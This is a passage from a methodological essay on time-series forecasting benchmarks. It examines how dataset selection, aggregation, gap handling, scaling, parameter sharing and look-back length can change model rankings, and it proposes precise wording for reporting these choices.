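| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.483 | 0.465 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 0.463 |

Excluding MotorImagery shrinks iTransformer's lead over TimeXer from 0.142 to a negligible 0.003. TimeMixer's averages are huge because its training failed to converge on Exchange. Excluding both datasets moves TimeMixer from last place to first.

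In the published table, TimeMixer's four scores on Electricity match its scores on ETTm2 to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. The error probably doesn't change that final ranking, because the true score would have to be about 0.194 to put iTransformer back in front, and no other model scored above 0.170 on either dataset.

Merging datasets can also change a ranking. In the original iTransformer paper, the model had the lowest squared error in 33.3 per cent of comparisons. When its authors averaged the four ETT datasets into one, the share rose to 71.4 per cent. Brigato and colleagues attribute the rise to this merging, but their table notes suggest a second cause, because the higher figure also averages over the four horizons. The percentages fit 12 wins out of 36 comparisons and five out of seven.

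There is a good case for merging the ETT datasets when counting wins. ETTh1 and ETTm1 describe the same machine at two time steps, so counting all four ETT datasets separately counts each of two electrical transformers twice. TimeXer reports wins on six of seven datasets, and four of those six are ETT datasets. Either way of counting is defensible, but an author who chooses after seeing the results can pick the count that favors the new model, so a paper should report both.

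Leaving a dataset out can also be justified. The ILI dataset, which contains weekly counts of influenza-like illness, has only 966 rows. In the experiments of *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, it provided 69 training windows and two validation windows. Two windows that overlap heavily are not enough to choose settings reliably.

### Whether the usual datasets represent forecasting

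A paper could report results on every standard dataset in full and still show little about forecasting in general. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) describes long-range forecasting research as a game in which models compete for marginal reductions in error on a few datasets with fixed horizons. Several critics in 2026 argued that these datasets are also a poor sample.

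Saqur and colleagues object that the data are too periodic. Electricity use, road traffic and temperature follow daily cycles that continue from the training period into the test period, so a model can get close to a good score just by learning to repeat them. Series with sudden breaks or changing volatility are largely missing.

Their evidence comes from a plain autoregression, a classical method that forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 96 hours, its mean squared error was 0.358, against 0.386 listed for iTransformer and 0.361 for TimeMixer++, a neural network from 2025. At 720 hours, its lead was larger, with 0.424 against 0.503 and 0.467. Saqur and colleagues copied the neural networks' scores from another paper, and they list three different scores for DLinear on the same task, from 0.375 to 0.397, so small gaps in their table mean little.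 But their argument only requires that a very simple method keeps up, and the figures support that, at least for ETT.

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, have a different complaint, about GIFT-Eval, a large and more recent collection. Half of its series have fewer than 200 values, so nobody can use them to test a model with a look-back of 512 steps. To examine the mix of series, Xue and colleagues gave each one three scores between 0 and 1:

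- trend, the strength of long-term drift compared with the irregular remainder;
- seasonality, the same for the repeating cycle;
- forecastability, which is high when a few regular frequencies make up most of the signal and near 0 for pure noise.

Rating each series as high or low on trend, seasonality and forecastability, with a threshold of 0.4, gives eight types. In GIFT-Eval, 50.7 per cent of the series were low on all three. In an older group of datasets (ETT, Electricity, Weather and road traffic), most series had low trend but high seasonality and forecastability, though Xue and colleagues give the share as 65.8 per cent in one place and 76.2 per cent in another. So the older datasets are mostly regular, as Saqur and colleagues say, while the typical GIFT-Eval series is short and close to noise. An average score over either collection therefore mainly reflects performance on its most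 common type of series.

Xue and colleagues built a replacement with about 160 series of each type, 1,290 in total, from the software traffic of the payment company Alipay. This balance doesn't make the set representative, because the eight types don't occur equally often in practice, and traffic on one company's servers may behave quite unlike hospital admissions even when the three scores agree. The series were private, so pretrained models are unlikely to have been trained on them. The description of the underlying data is inconsistent, with a table listing 22,522 ten-minute series and 12,544 hourly ones while the text gives 14,244 and 16,746.

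The choice of benchmark can change which model a team would recommend. Crossformer, a Transformer model from 2023, came first of ten models on the Alipay data, with a mean absolute error of 0.279 against 0.301 for iTransformer. But in the scores that Saqur and colleagues collected for ETTh2 at 96 hours, Crossformer's mean squared error was 0.745 and iTransformer's was 0.297. The settings and error measures also differ, so the data may not fully explain the reversal.

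Shared datasets, even flawed ones, let people compare results, which would be impossible if each team picked its own more realistic data. Critics of these datasets largely accept this. Saqur and colleagues want shared benchmarks with fixed public splits, and Xue and colleagues complain that forecasters use ad hoc collections that are often incomparable. But the ETTh1 case shows that a shared name doesn't guarantee shared data. The need for comparison is also no reason to use only shared datasets. Authors can report results on a complete shared benchmark and, separately, on data that resemble their intended use.

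### Wording that identifies the data

A sufficient description includes the file's name and version, the rows and series kept, and the rule for selecting them. For the usual ETTh1 subset, authors could write: "ETTh1, 17,420 hourly rows from 1 July 2016 00:00 to 26 June 2018 19:00; we used the first 14,400, to 20 February 2018 23:00."

Authors who filter a collection also need to publish a list of the series they kept. Koumar and colleagues make this easy, because their download page on the data repository Zenodo gives a version number and a checksum (a short code that changes if the contents change) for each file, and each part of the dataset includes a list of identifiers. A statement with an invented filter might be: "CESNET-TimeSeries24, Zenodo version v1 of 27 September 2024, full set of IP addresses, hourly files. Of 275,124 addresses, we kept the 41,870 with at least 500 hourly values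 before 1 March 2024. Their identifiers are in the file kept_ids.csv, published with our code."

Authors who average series should give the result a new name, such as "mean of 75 M4-Monthly series", and describe the steps as Jerome and Simon do.

Authors also need to explain their choice of datasets and name any they tried and dropped, for example: "We report results on eight of the benchmark's nine datasets. We excluded ILI because it has only two validation windows at our look-back length. We ran the model on no other datasets. We count the four ETT datasets separately, and the appendix gives the results with the four averaged."

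## Time step, missing values and transformations

Before fitting a model, researchers often sum or average the readings over a longer time step, fill gaps and rescale the values, so two teams that start from the same rows of a file can train on different numbers. Any of these steps can change the measured error by more than the difference between two good models.

### The time step

Suppose a town uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, and a model's hourly forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 10, or 10 per cent. Someone adds up the 24 forecasts to get a daily total, which should be 2,400. If the hourly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the daily error has a standard deviation of 10 × √24 = 49, only 2 per cent. But if the model misjudged the temperature and missed by the same amount all day, nothing cancels, and the daily error is still 10 per cent.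 Real errors usually lie somewhere between. If the errors of any two hours in the day have a correlation of ρ, the relative error of the daily total is

$$0.10\sqrt{\frac{1+23\rho}{24}}$$

which is 3.7 per cent for a correlation of 0.1 and 7.2 per cent for 0.5.

A paper that reports a 2 per cent error on daily data does not necessarily have more accurate forecasts than one that reports 10 per cent on hourly data. Both figures could come from the same forecasts. The daily error cannot be calculated from the hourly error alone, because it also depends on how the hourly errors are correlated. Which figure matters depends on the use: an operator preparing for the evening peak needs the hourly one, while a company buying gas for the month may care only about totals.

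Readers also need to know how the authors combined the short intervals into long ones. Koumar and colleagues measured internet traffic every ten minutes and derived their hourly and daily data with three different rules:

| Quantity | How the ten-minute values combine |
|---|---|
| Connections, packets, bytes | sum |
| Unique destinations (addresses, networks, ports) | sum, mean and standard deviation |
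| Ratios and averages, such as the share of packets sent by the TCP protocol | mean |

Summing ten-minute counts gives the correct hourly total for bytes but not for unique destinations. If a computer contacts the same ten servers in each of the six ten-minute intervals of an hour, the sum is 60 but the true hourly count is 10. If it contacts ten new servers each time, the true count is 60. The ten-minute counts are identical in both cases, so the hourly count can't be calculated from them, and Koumar and colleagues publish three summaries in its place.

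Averaging a ratio over intervals gives an interval with ten packets the same weight as one with a million. Suppose a computer sends a million packets by TCP in one interval and ten packets by UDP, the other main protocol, in each of the remaining five. The mean of the six TCP shares is 0.17, although TCP carried more than 99.99 per cent of the packets.

These rules are easy to misdescribe. Liu, Farkiani and Crowley (2025), in *Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting*, tested a pretrained forecasting model on the number of bytes in the same data, and wrote that the hourly and daily values were averages, when for bytes they are sums. The mistake probably didn't affect their scores, because they rescaled each series to its own minimum and maximum, which cancels any constant factor. But a reader who used the description to convert an hourly error back into bytes would be off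 by a factor of six.

The measuring equipment can also set a lower limit on the time step. CESNET's probes report a long connection in pieces of up to five minutes, so at shorter time steps a steady download would show false spikes and gaps. Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) therefore chose ten minutes, twice the length of the longest piece, for *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, a 995-day successor to the first dataset.

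The new dataset numbers its intervals in universal time, but people get up and go to work by local time, so the daily pattern shifts by an hour relative to the numbering at each of the six clock changes. Computing daily totals by local date avoids this shift, but produces one 23-hour day and one 25-hour day each year, which changes the totals for those days by about 4 per cent. Either choice is acceptable if the paper states the time zone.

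### Why a value is missing

In the first CESNET dataset, gaps made up more than 80 per cent of the average address's series at a ten-minute time step and more than 40 per cent at a one-day step. A gap can mean that nothing happened, that the equipment failed, or that somebody removed the data, and each case calls for different treatment.

Most of the CESNET gaps are probably periods with no traffic. At the daily step, many series had values on 60 to 70 per cent of days, and Koumar and colleagues point out that 67.5 per cent of the days were working days. Those series look like they come from office computers that people switch off at weekends. For such a gap, zero is the correct number of bytes but not a correct TCP share, because a computer that sent nothing has no TCP share, and Koumar and colleagues use 0 to mean that all the traffic went by UDP.

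Equipment failures can be hard to spot because they don't always leave gaps in the data. According to the 2026 paper, the probe that broke down in May 2024 failed only partially. For a fortnight, recorded traffic fell to a median of about 43 per cent of its usual level, but it never reached zero. Software that finds or fills empty intervals would not detect this fault. A forecaster who didn't know about it would see a large drop in traffic at about the time students leave for the summer, and could mistake it for a seasonal change.

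The longer dataset also has real blackouts, the longest of which lasted almost 16 days, from 29 April to 15 May 2026. Koumar and colleagues advise users to mask such periods, meaning to leave them out of the calculation, rather than fill them with estimates. Their suggested test period runs from October 2025 to June 2026 and contains about 18 days of blackouts out of 265. Filling these with zeros would make nearly 7 per cent of the test period falsely show no traffic on a network that serves half a million people a day.

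Filtering also leaves gaps. Koumar and colleagues deleted connections that consisted of a single opening packet, since these mostly come from scanners probing the network. If an address received only such packets in an interval, that interval is empty in the published data.

The wording of Koumar and colleagues' rule for dropping nearly empty series also mattered. Over 40 weeks, "100 values or fewer" and "more than 99.75 per cent empty" describe the same series. Over 995 days, the percentage corresponds to 358 values. They kept the percentage, and 21,581 addresses from the first dataset no longer qualified. A threshold of 100 values would have kept all of them, because the longer series begin with the same 40 weeks.

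Authors should also state the denominator of any gap percentage. Liu and colleagues write that at ten minutes, 99.94 per cent of the address-level intervals "contain gaps". This is almost certainly the share of addresses with at least one gap, because if that many intervals were empty, the average address would have 24 values out of 40,320 and the filter would have removed it. The share of addresses is a much weaker measure of missing data, since one empty interval in 40 weeks is enough for an address to count.

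An average also obscures differences between addresses. In the 2026 dataset, 82 per cent of addresses are more than four-fifths empty, and only 2.8 per cent are at most one-fifth empty. Koumar and colleagues note that forecasting papers tend to demonstrate their methods on dense series. For testing on both kinds, they supply five samples of 1,000 addresses each, grouped by the share of missing values. They warn against pooling the samples, which would give the emptiest group 20 per cent of the weight instead of 82.

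### Filling the gaps and scoring them

The treatment of gaps can reverse a ranking. Take a series of 100 steps in which 20 have the value 50 and the other 80 are empty. Three forecasters try to predict it. One always forecasts 0, one always forecasts 50, and one knows exactly when the active steps will come but forecasts 40 for them instead of 50. Their mean absolute errors are:

| Forecast | Empty steps filled with 0, all 100 scored | Only the 20 active steps scored |
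|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Always 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 when active, otherwise 0 | 2 | 10 |

The forecast of 50 is perfect on the active steps, even though it is wrong four times out of five overall. The forecast of 0 is useless but gets a respectable score when all steps are counted. Both ways of scoring are valid, but they measure different things. Scoring all the steps tests how well a forecaster predicts traffic, while scoring only the active steps tests how well it predicts the amount of traffic when there is any. Results on a sparse series are nearly uninformative unless the paper states which steps it scored.

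Koumar, Smoleň and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Real-World ISP Network Traffic Forecasting*, filled all the CESNET gaps with zeros and trained seven kinds of neural network on the hourly data. For individual addresses, the models did worse on series with more missing values (the correlation between the share of missing values and R² was −0.69). They take this as a sign that missing data hurts forecasts, but the correlation could also arise because an address that is silent most of the time and then sends a burst is hard to forecast even with a complete record.

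In road traffic data, by contrast, a zero is often a fault. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) reports that when sensors fail in PeMS, the archive of California's freeway detectors, some failures become false zeros after preprocessing and others appear as constant or abnormally high readings. Many researchers therefore leave zeros out of the score. *STGAtt* (2025), a paper on a traffic-flow model, does so on the grounds that zero flow often means a road closure or a system error. Excluding system errors is clearly right, but a closed road really does carry no cars, and a traffic manager might want to know how the model copes with one.

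The effect of scoring missing readings as zeros varies a lot between datasets that researchers often use together. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) reports that 8.11 per cent of the values are missing in METR-LA, which covers Los Angeles, and 0.003 per cent in PEMS-BAY, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 3 miles per hour on average where there are real readings, and are about 55 where readings are missing. Scoring the missing readings as zeros would raise its mean absolute error from 3 to about 7.2 in METR-LA, but by less than 0.01 in PEMS-BAY.

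The effect of excluding zeros depends on whether a team does it before or after standardising the data. If the speeds have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, standardising turns a raw zero into −2.5 and an ordinary speed of 50 into 0. A filter that removes zeros after this step removes normal traffic and keeps the faults. *GAS-PFN* (2026), which introduces another traffic model, rules this out in one sentence by stating that the comparison with zero is exact and uses values returned to the original scale.

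Filling gaps in a model's inputs is a separate decision from scoring them, and a more sophisticated filling method doesn't always improve forecasts. *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) describes a test on PEMS-BAY with 40 per cent of the values removed. When a neural network, TimesNet, estimated the missing values first, the mean absolute error of the forecaster TimeXer rose from 0.125 to 0.135, and its mean squared error from 0.051 to 0.073. The paper cites this result as evidence that filling harms forecasts, but in the same table filling reduced the error of DLinear, a simple linear model, from 0.156 to 0.148, so the effect depends on the forecaster. Artificial gaps are also easier to handle than those left by a faulty sensor, because no fault has affected the surrounding values.

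Some ways of filling gaps use future values. Suppose the town's meter fails from 22:00 until 02:00 and the model makes its forecast at midnight. Backward filling, which uses the next valid reading, would end the look-back window with two copies of the 02:00 value, recorded two hours after the forecast origin. Linear interpolation across the gap has the same fault in a milder form. The documentation for *TimeSeriesDataFrame.fill_missing_values* in the forecasting library AutoGluon warns that backward filling may leak information in this way. Forward filling, which repeats the last value before the gap, is safe.

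The order of the steps also matters, and "we standardised the data and filled missing values with zeros" could describe either order. CESNET's *Handling missing data*, a tutorial for the software that loads its datasets, shows that users can choose whether to fill gaps before or after transforming the data. In the 100-step example, filling with zeros first gives a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, so standardising turns the active steps into 2 and the empty ones into −0.5. If the data are standardised first, using only the 20 real values, the standard deviation is 0 and the calculation fails.

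### Scaling, differencing and Box-Cox

Researchers transform a series to make it easier to model, and must then reverse the transformation to get a forecast in the original units. Three transformations are common, and a fourth happens inside the model.

*Scaling* changes the units. Researchers use standardisation (z-score scaling), which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and min–max scaling, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. To reverse either one, they multiply by the divisor and add back the number they subtracted.

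*Differencing* replaces each value with its change since the previous step, x(t) − x(t−1), which removes a steady trend. To reverse it, researchers add the forecast changes to the last known value, so errors can build up. A model that overestimates each hourly change by 1 megawatt is 24 megawatts too high after a day. Seasonal differencing instead subtracts the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour the day before.

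The *Box–Cox transformation* shrinks large values more than small ones, which helps when a series fluctuates more as it grows. With a parameter λ,

$$w_t = \begin{cases} (x_t^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda & \lambda \neq 0 \\ \ln x_t & \lambda = 0 \end{cases}$$

Reversing the transformation needs care. With λ = 0 (a log transformation), an error of 1 on the transformed scale multiplies the forecast by about 2.7. If the errors on the log scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, simply reversing the transformation gives the median of the possible outcomes, and the mean is 13 per cent higher. Some authors correct for this and some don't, so a paper should state whether its forecasts are corrected.

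Many recent models also normalise internally. RevIN, a widely used component included in PatchTST, subtracts the mean of each look-back window, divides by the window's standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast. An ordinary scaler keeps one mean and one standard deviation from the training period, but RevIN computes new ones for every forecast, using only values from before the forecast origin, so the model can follow a rising series. Authors often apply both kinds of normalisation, so "we standardised the data" can be an incomplete description.

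Researchers must estimate all advance parameters (the mean, the standard deviation, the minimum and maximum, λ) from the training data alone. Even a mean can leak information about the test period. Suppose a team standardises a whole series and then trains on the first 70 per cent. If the training values average −0.5, the remaining 30 per cent must average +1.17, because the whole series averages zero. Anyone holding only the training data could work out the average level of the period that the model is supposed to forecast.

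Koumar, Smoleň and colleagues correctly fitted their min–max scaler on the training period. Their simplest baseline, which forecasts the mean of the look-back window, had an average root mean squared error of 1.01 on individual addresses. That would be impossible if all the values lay between 0 and 1, so some addresses must have sent far more traffic in the test period than they ever did in training. Liu and colleagues also scaled each series by its minimum and maximum, but they don't say which period these came from. If they used the whole series, a burst in the test period would shrink every error in proportion, and that alone would make their scores look better than the benchmark's.

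A paper should also report whether it used one scaler per series or one for all of them. CESNET's software can do either. With a single min–max scaler, the busiest server sets the maximum, so most computers' scaled values end up close to zero.

### How much the choice of transformations matters

Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, measured the effect of these choices. They turned Box–Cox, seasonal differencing, ordinary differencing and z-score scaling on or off in every combination, which gave 16 pipelines. They ran 11 forecasting models through each pipeline on 29,000 series from the M4 competition, about 5.1 million experiments in total. Because 24,000 of the series were quarterly, the averages mostly describe short economic and business records, not hourly sensor data.

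Their main finding is that choosing the best pipeline for each series improved the models by about 27 to 87 per cent. Exponential smoothing improved least and Informer, an early Transformer forecaster, improved most.

The 27 to 87 per cent is an upper limit, what someone could gain who knew in advance which of the 16 pipelines would work best for each series, because they chose the pipelines using test scores. They call this per-series choice an "Oracle" and write that with it all models "improve by definition". That holds only if the choice used the same scores that the paper reports, because a pipeline chosen on validation data can turn out worse than no pipeline at all. They estimated each transformation's parameters from training data only, so the test data influenced only the choice of pipeline. Any forecaster could obtain the gain if the pipelines had been chosen on validation data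 and then scored on test data.

Part of the 27 per cent gain is luck. Suppose the 16 pipelines were equally good for some series and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the mean. If the scores were independent, the best would on average be 35 per cent below the mean. Scores on the same series aren't independent, so the effect of luck is presumably smaller. But the quarterly series have only eight test values each, so chance could still account for much of the gain.

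The comparison also starts from untransformed data, which makes the top figure look better than it should, since hardly anyone would feed raw values to Informer. Z-score scaling, the usual minimum, is a fairer starting point, and the table shows some of the models' scores with that scaling as the baseline. The scores are mean absolute scaled errors, which divide a model's error by the error of a simple forecast that repeats past values, measured on the training data, so lower is better.

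| Model | Z-score scaling only | Best single pipeline for all series | Best pipeline for each series ("Oracle") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Theta (a classical method) | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.41 |
| PatchTST | 2.66 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| XGBoost | 3.71 | 2.16 | 1.24 |
| MLP (a plain neural network) | 4.86 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Informer | 5.51 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

The middle column is the most informative. The choice of pipeline there also uses the reported scores, but picking one of 16 for 29,000 series leaves little room for luck. Informer and the plain neural network move from far behind PatchTST to ahead of it. Those two rank first in the last column, but that column should carry less weight because choosing the best of 16 results favours models whose results vary widely between pipelines.

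More preprocessing sometimes made forecasts worse. The average error of linear regression reached about 10³⁷ with Box–Cox and both kinds of differencing. Padilha and colleagues explain that the differencing amplified the noise in series without a seasonal pattern, and that reversing Box–Cox then magnified the bad forecasts exponentially.

They conclude that benchmarks that use one simple pipeline for every model are biased towards models that do their own preprocessing, such as PatchTST with RevIN or ARIMA with its differencing. Built-in normalisation is arguably part of the model, though, since users who install PatchTST get RevIN with it. Comparing complete methods is therefore fair when a paper claims that its method forecasts better. A paper that claims a new network architecture is better needs to give the older architecture the same transformations first. The middle column suggests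 that this would close a good part of some published gaps. How much would remain after proper tuning is an open question, because Padilha and colleagues kept each model's other settings fixed.

### Wording for the time step, gaps and transformations

For the town's electricity, a sufficient description might be:

"The series is hourly mean demand in megawatts, averaged from four 15-minute readings. Time stamps are in UTC and mark the start of the hour. The meter failed for 14 of the 1,200 hours, eight of them in the test period. We filled these hours in the inputs with the last earlier reading and excluded them from all scores. We standardised the series with the mean and standard deviation of 1 January to 4 February, and converted the forecasts back to megawatts before scoring. The model also normalises each look-back window (RevIN). We chose this pipeline from four candidates on the validation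 period, 5 to 9 February."

A dataset with many sparse series needs a few more details. For CESNET's, with an invented gap figure:

"We summed each address's bytes by hour. On average, 71 per cent of an address's hours were empty. We treated these as zero traffic and scored them. We excluded the hours in the dataset's outage table from training and scoring. We also excluded 21 May to 4 June 2024, a period missing from the table, when a probe lost part of its capacity. After filling the empty hours, we fitted one min–max scaler per address on the training period."

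## Inputs and model form: univariate, multivariate, global and local

Two teams can prepare the same data identically and still give their models different information for each forecast. Papers often describe these choices only as "multivariate", which has several meanings.

### What "multivariate" can describe

"Multivariate" can describe the data, the model or the score. ETTh1 is multivariate data because it records seven variables every hour, including a transformer's oil temperature. A model is multivariate if it uses past values of some variables to forecast others. PatchTST doesn't, although it appears in tables headed "multivariate forecasting". The score can cover all seven variables or only the oil temperature.

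According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), "multivariate forecasting" can mean either using other series to produce a forecast or forecasting several variables at once. Some experiments are hard to classify under these definitions. For example, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, trained neural networks to predict both electricity load and variables such as temperature, but scored only the load forecasts.

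Which model ranks first can depend on which variables are scored. Suppose model A has an error of 0.10 on oil temperature and 0.40 on each of the other six variables, while model B has 0.25 and 0.35. B has the lower average error across all seven (0.336 against 0.357), but its error on oil temperature is 2.5 times A's.

### Joint, global, local and hybrid models

Whether the series share parameters is a separate question. For N series, let $y^i_{t-W+1:t}$ be the look-back window of series i, and let Y stand for all N series together. Moretti and colleagues distinguish four forms, here in the notation used earlier:

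$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{joint:}\quad & \hat{Y}_{t+1:t+H} = F(Y_{t-W+1:t};\ \theta) \\
\text{global:}\quad & \hat{y}^{\,i}_{t+1:t+H} = F(y^{\,i}_{t-W+1:t};\ \theta) \\
\text{local:}\quad & \hat{y}^{\,i}_{t+1:t+H} = F(y^{\,i}_{t-W+1:t};\ \theta^{\,i}) \\
\text{hybrid:}\quad & \hat{y}^{\,i}_{t+1:t+H} = F(y^{\,i}_{t-W+1:t};\ \theta,\ \phi^{\,i})
\end{aligned}
$$

A joint model takes all the series as input and forecasts them together. A global model applies one set of parameters θ to each series in turn, and a local model has a separate set for each. A hybrid model shares most parameters across series but adds a few, φ, for each one.

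The difference in size is enormous. Here are the numbers of weights in the simplest linear version of each form, for the 321 customers of the Electricity dataset, with a look-back and a horizon of 96 hours:

| Form | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | (321 × 96)² | 949,625,856 |
| Local | 321 × 96² | 2,958,336 |
| Hybrid (one offset per customer and forecast step) | 96² + 321 × 96 | 40,032 |
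| Global | 96² | 9,216 |

The training period gives the joint model about 18,200 windows to fit 950 million weights. The global model can count each customer's window as a separate example, so it has 5.8 million examples for 9,216 weights. Practical joint networks compress their inputs and need far fewer weights, but they still have fewer training examples than the global model.

Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, stress that "global" and "local" describe how researchers estimate the parameters, not whether the series depend on each other. A model can therefore be both global and multivariate. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, give the example of a dataset with energy use and income for households around the world. A model that used each household's income to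 forecast its energy use would be multivariate, and it would also be global if it shared its parameters across all households.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a global method can produce the same forecasts as any set of local ones, even though it shares parameters across different series. Their proof assumes that the model receives each whole series. If it receives only a short window, a global model must give the same forecast for any two series whose recent values are identical. Local models can still forecast those series differently, based on their different histories. Global models may therefore need a longer look-back than local ones.

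The form also determines which series a model can forecast. A global model can produce forecasts for a customer who joined yesterday, whereas a hybrid model has no series-specific parameters φ for that customer.

### How separate customers became one signal

Electricity and road traffic datasets are collections of similar series, one per customer or sensor. According to Moretti and colleagues, the 2021 Informer paper introduced a popular benchmark that treated each collection as a single multivariate sequence, and many later papers copied this setup. Two results challenged it in 2023. Simple linear models beat most of the new Transformers, and PatchTST did even better by processing each series separately with shared parameters. Its inventors called this "channel independence", but on these datasets it is essentially the global approach forecasters already knew.

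*The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (2023) argues that models that combine information across series can represent more patterns but often forecast poorly when the data drift. Later designs such as iTransformer kept parameters shared across series and reintroduced mixing between them.

The 21 series in the Weather dataset measure different quantities. Moretti and colleagues found that a local linear model had a lower mean squared error on this dataset than a global one (0.144 against 0.174), and that the local model also beat every neural network in the comparison. On Traffic, where all the sensors measure the same thing, the global linear model did better (0.410 against 0.426).

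A model's name doesn't always identify its form. DLinear can be global or local depending on its settings. In a test on the Weather dataset with a shorter look-back, the global version scored 0.196 and the local version 0.161.

### What the hidden choices do to a ranking

Moretti and colleagues measured several such choices on four datasets: Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar (the output of 137 solar plants). They trained each model with three random seeds and scored forecasts 96 steps ahead, mostly with a look-back of 96. In one experiment, they removed the per-series parameters from models that had them and added them to models that did not. Two of the models show why this matters:

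| Mean squared error | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer, hybrid (original design) | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.464 | 0.366 |
| TimeMixer, global | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.463 | 0.367 |
| iTransformer, hybrid | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.435 | 0.189 |
| iTransformer, global (original design) | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.409 | 0.197 |

In their original designs, TimeMixer beats iTransformer on Electricity and Weather. When both models are hybrid or both are global, iTransformer does better on both datasets. TimeMixer's lead came from its per-series parameters, which Moretti and colleagues found in its normalisation code.

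The parameters don't always help. They cut TimeMixer's error on Electricity by 16 per cent but raised iTransformer's on Traffic by 6 per cent. The hybrid version won 11 of 16 comparisons across four models and four datasets, but lost all four on Traffic. Most of the differences were much larger than those between seeds. But Moretti and colleagues kept the other settings fixed, and with tuning TimeMixer reached 0.199 on Solar, so the 0.366 in the table is far from its best result.

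The second experiment tested calendar covariates, such as the hour of the day, which iTransformer's original code uses and PatchTST's does not. Adding them cut PatchTST's error on Traffic from 0.383 to 0.355. On Solar, iTransformer's error is 12 per cent lower than PatchTST's with the published designs (0.197 against 0.225), but this lead disappears when both models have the covariates, with PatchTST scoring 0.196. Covariates helped in 17 of 20 comparisons.

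The last experiment tested iTransformer's attention layer, which lets the forecast for one series draw on the others. Moretti and colleagues replaced it with a plain layer that doesn't use the other series. The error hardly changed on Electricity (0.148 with attention, 0.149 without), Weather (0.171 for both) and Traffic (0.393 with, 0.390 without), and fell on Solar from 0.208 to 0.194. Across the four datasets, three look-back lengths and four horizons, removing attention lowered the squared error in 35 of 48 comparisons and raised it in ten.

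To credit a new component, an author therefore has to compare the model with and without it, keeping the parameter sharing, covariates and look-back the same. Under roughly those conditions, the gaps between architectures were small but not zero. PatchTST's error on Traffic was 5 per cent lower than that of the best plain network Moretti and colleagues built for reference.

They also discuss two objections. One is that the field's contradictory results come only from poor datasets and uneven tuning, so fixing those would be enough. They agree that both matter, but answer that undisclosed design differences would mislead readers even with good data and careful tuning. The Solar example supports their answer, since neither better tuning nor another dataset would reveal that only one model was given the time of day.

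The other objection is that comparing whole models under standard rules has driven progress without anyone isolating components, as in the ImageNet contest for image recognition and the M competitions for forecasting. As with built-in normalisation, this is a good argument for readers who only want to choose a complete model. But researchers who build on a result need to know why one model wins, and here they could easily have credited the wrong component.

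### When other series help

The attention result may reflect the choice of datasets rather than a general weakness of joint modelling. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of four models, a joint one that mixes the series and a separate one that does not. On the seven standard datasets, they count 21 wins for the separate versions and seven for the joint ones. On six simulated physical systems, such as a double pendulum, whose variables affect each other by construction, the joint versions won 18 of 24 comparisons.

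The published tables contain inconsistencies. For example, they list iTransformer's average error on Electricity as 0.220, but its errors at the four horizons average 0.164. In three of the 28 standard comparisons, one version won only because the other ran out of memory. The separate versions won 21 of the other 25 by the published averages, so the conclusion holds.

Abdelmalak and colleagues recommend choosing between the two versions with a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding the past of one series to a linear model improves its forecasts of another. But their scores for individual datasets are a weaker guide than the averages suggest. The simulated Hopfield system scored 2.86 and Electricity scored 4.34, which suggests stronger links in Electricity, yet joint modelling helped all four models on Hopfield and hurt all four on Electricity. A linear test can miss nonlinear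 dependence.

### The look-back window

Many papers give every model a look-back of 96 steps. Abdelmalak and colleagues instead let each model choose among 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720, using validation data, for each dataset and horizon. Model versions that treat the series separately chose 96 in 11 per cent of cases, against the 20 per cent expected if all five lengths were equally good. Versions that model the series jointly chose 96 or 192 in 55 per cent of cases, against an expected 40 per cent. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that a model without access to other series makes up for this with a longer history. Another possible reason, based on Montero-Manso and Hyndman's argument, is that a global model needs the longer history to tell the series apart.

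The look-back length can also reverse a ranking. On the Weather data at a horizon of 96, Crossformer had a lower error than TimeMixer when the look-back was 96 but a higher error when it was 336.

Other papers agree that look-back length matters but disagree on how much is enough. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), the model's average squared error fell from 0.354 to 0.287 when the look-back grew from 96 to 720 steps and nothing else changed. In *LETS Forecast* (2025), errors fell as the look-back grew to about 512 steps, then rose. *Beyond MSE* (2025) found little benefit beyond 336 steps on the hourly ETT data, and no general rule for exchange rates or influenza.

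A fixed 96 treats every model equally, in that each gets the same values. It isn't fair, because it favours whichever model happens to work best at that length, and readers take the result as a verdict on the models in general. The number 96 also has no constant meaning:

| Time step | What 96 steps cover | What the model cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days | the same weekday last week |
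| 15 minutes | 1 day | any earlier day |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours | a full daily cycle |

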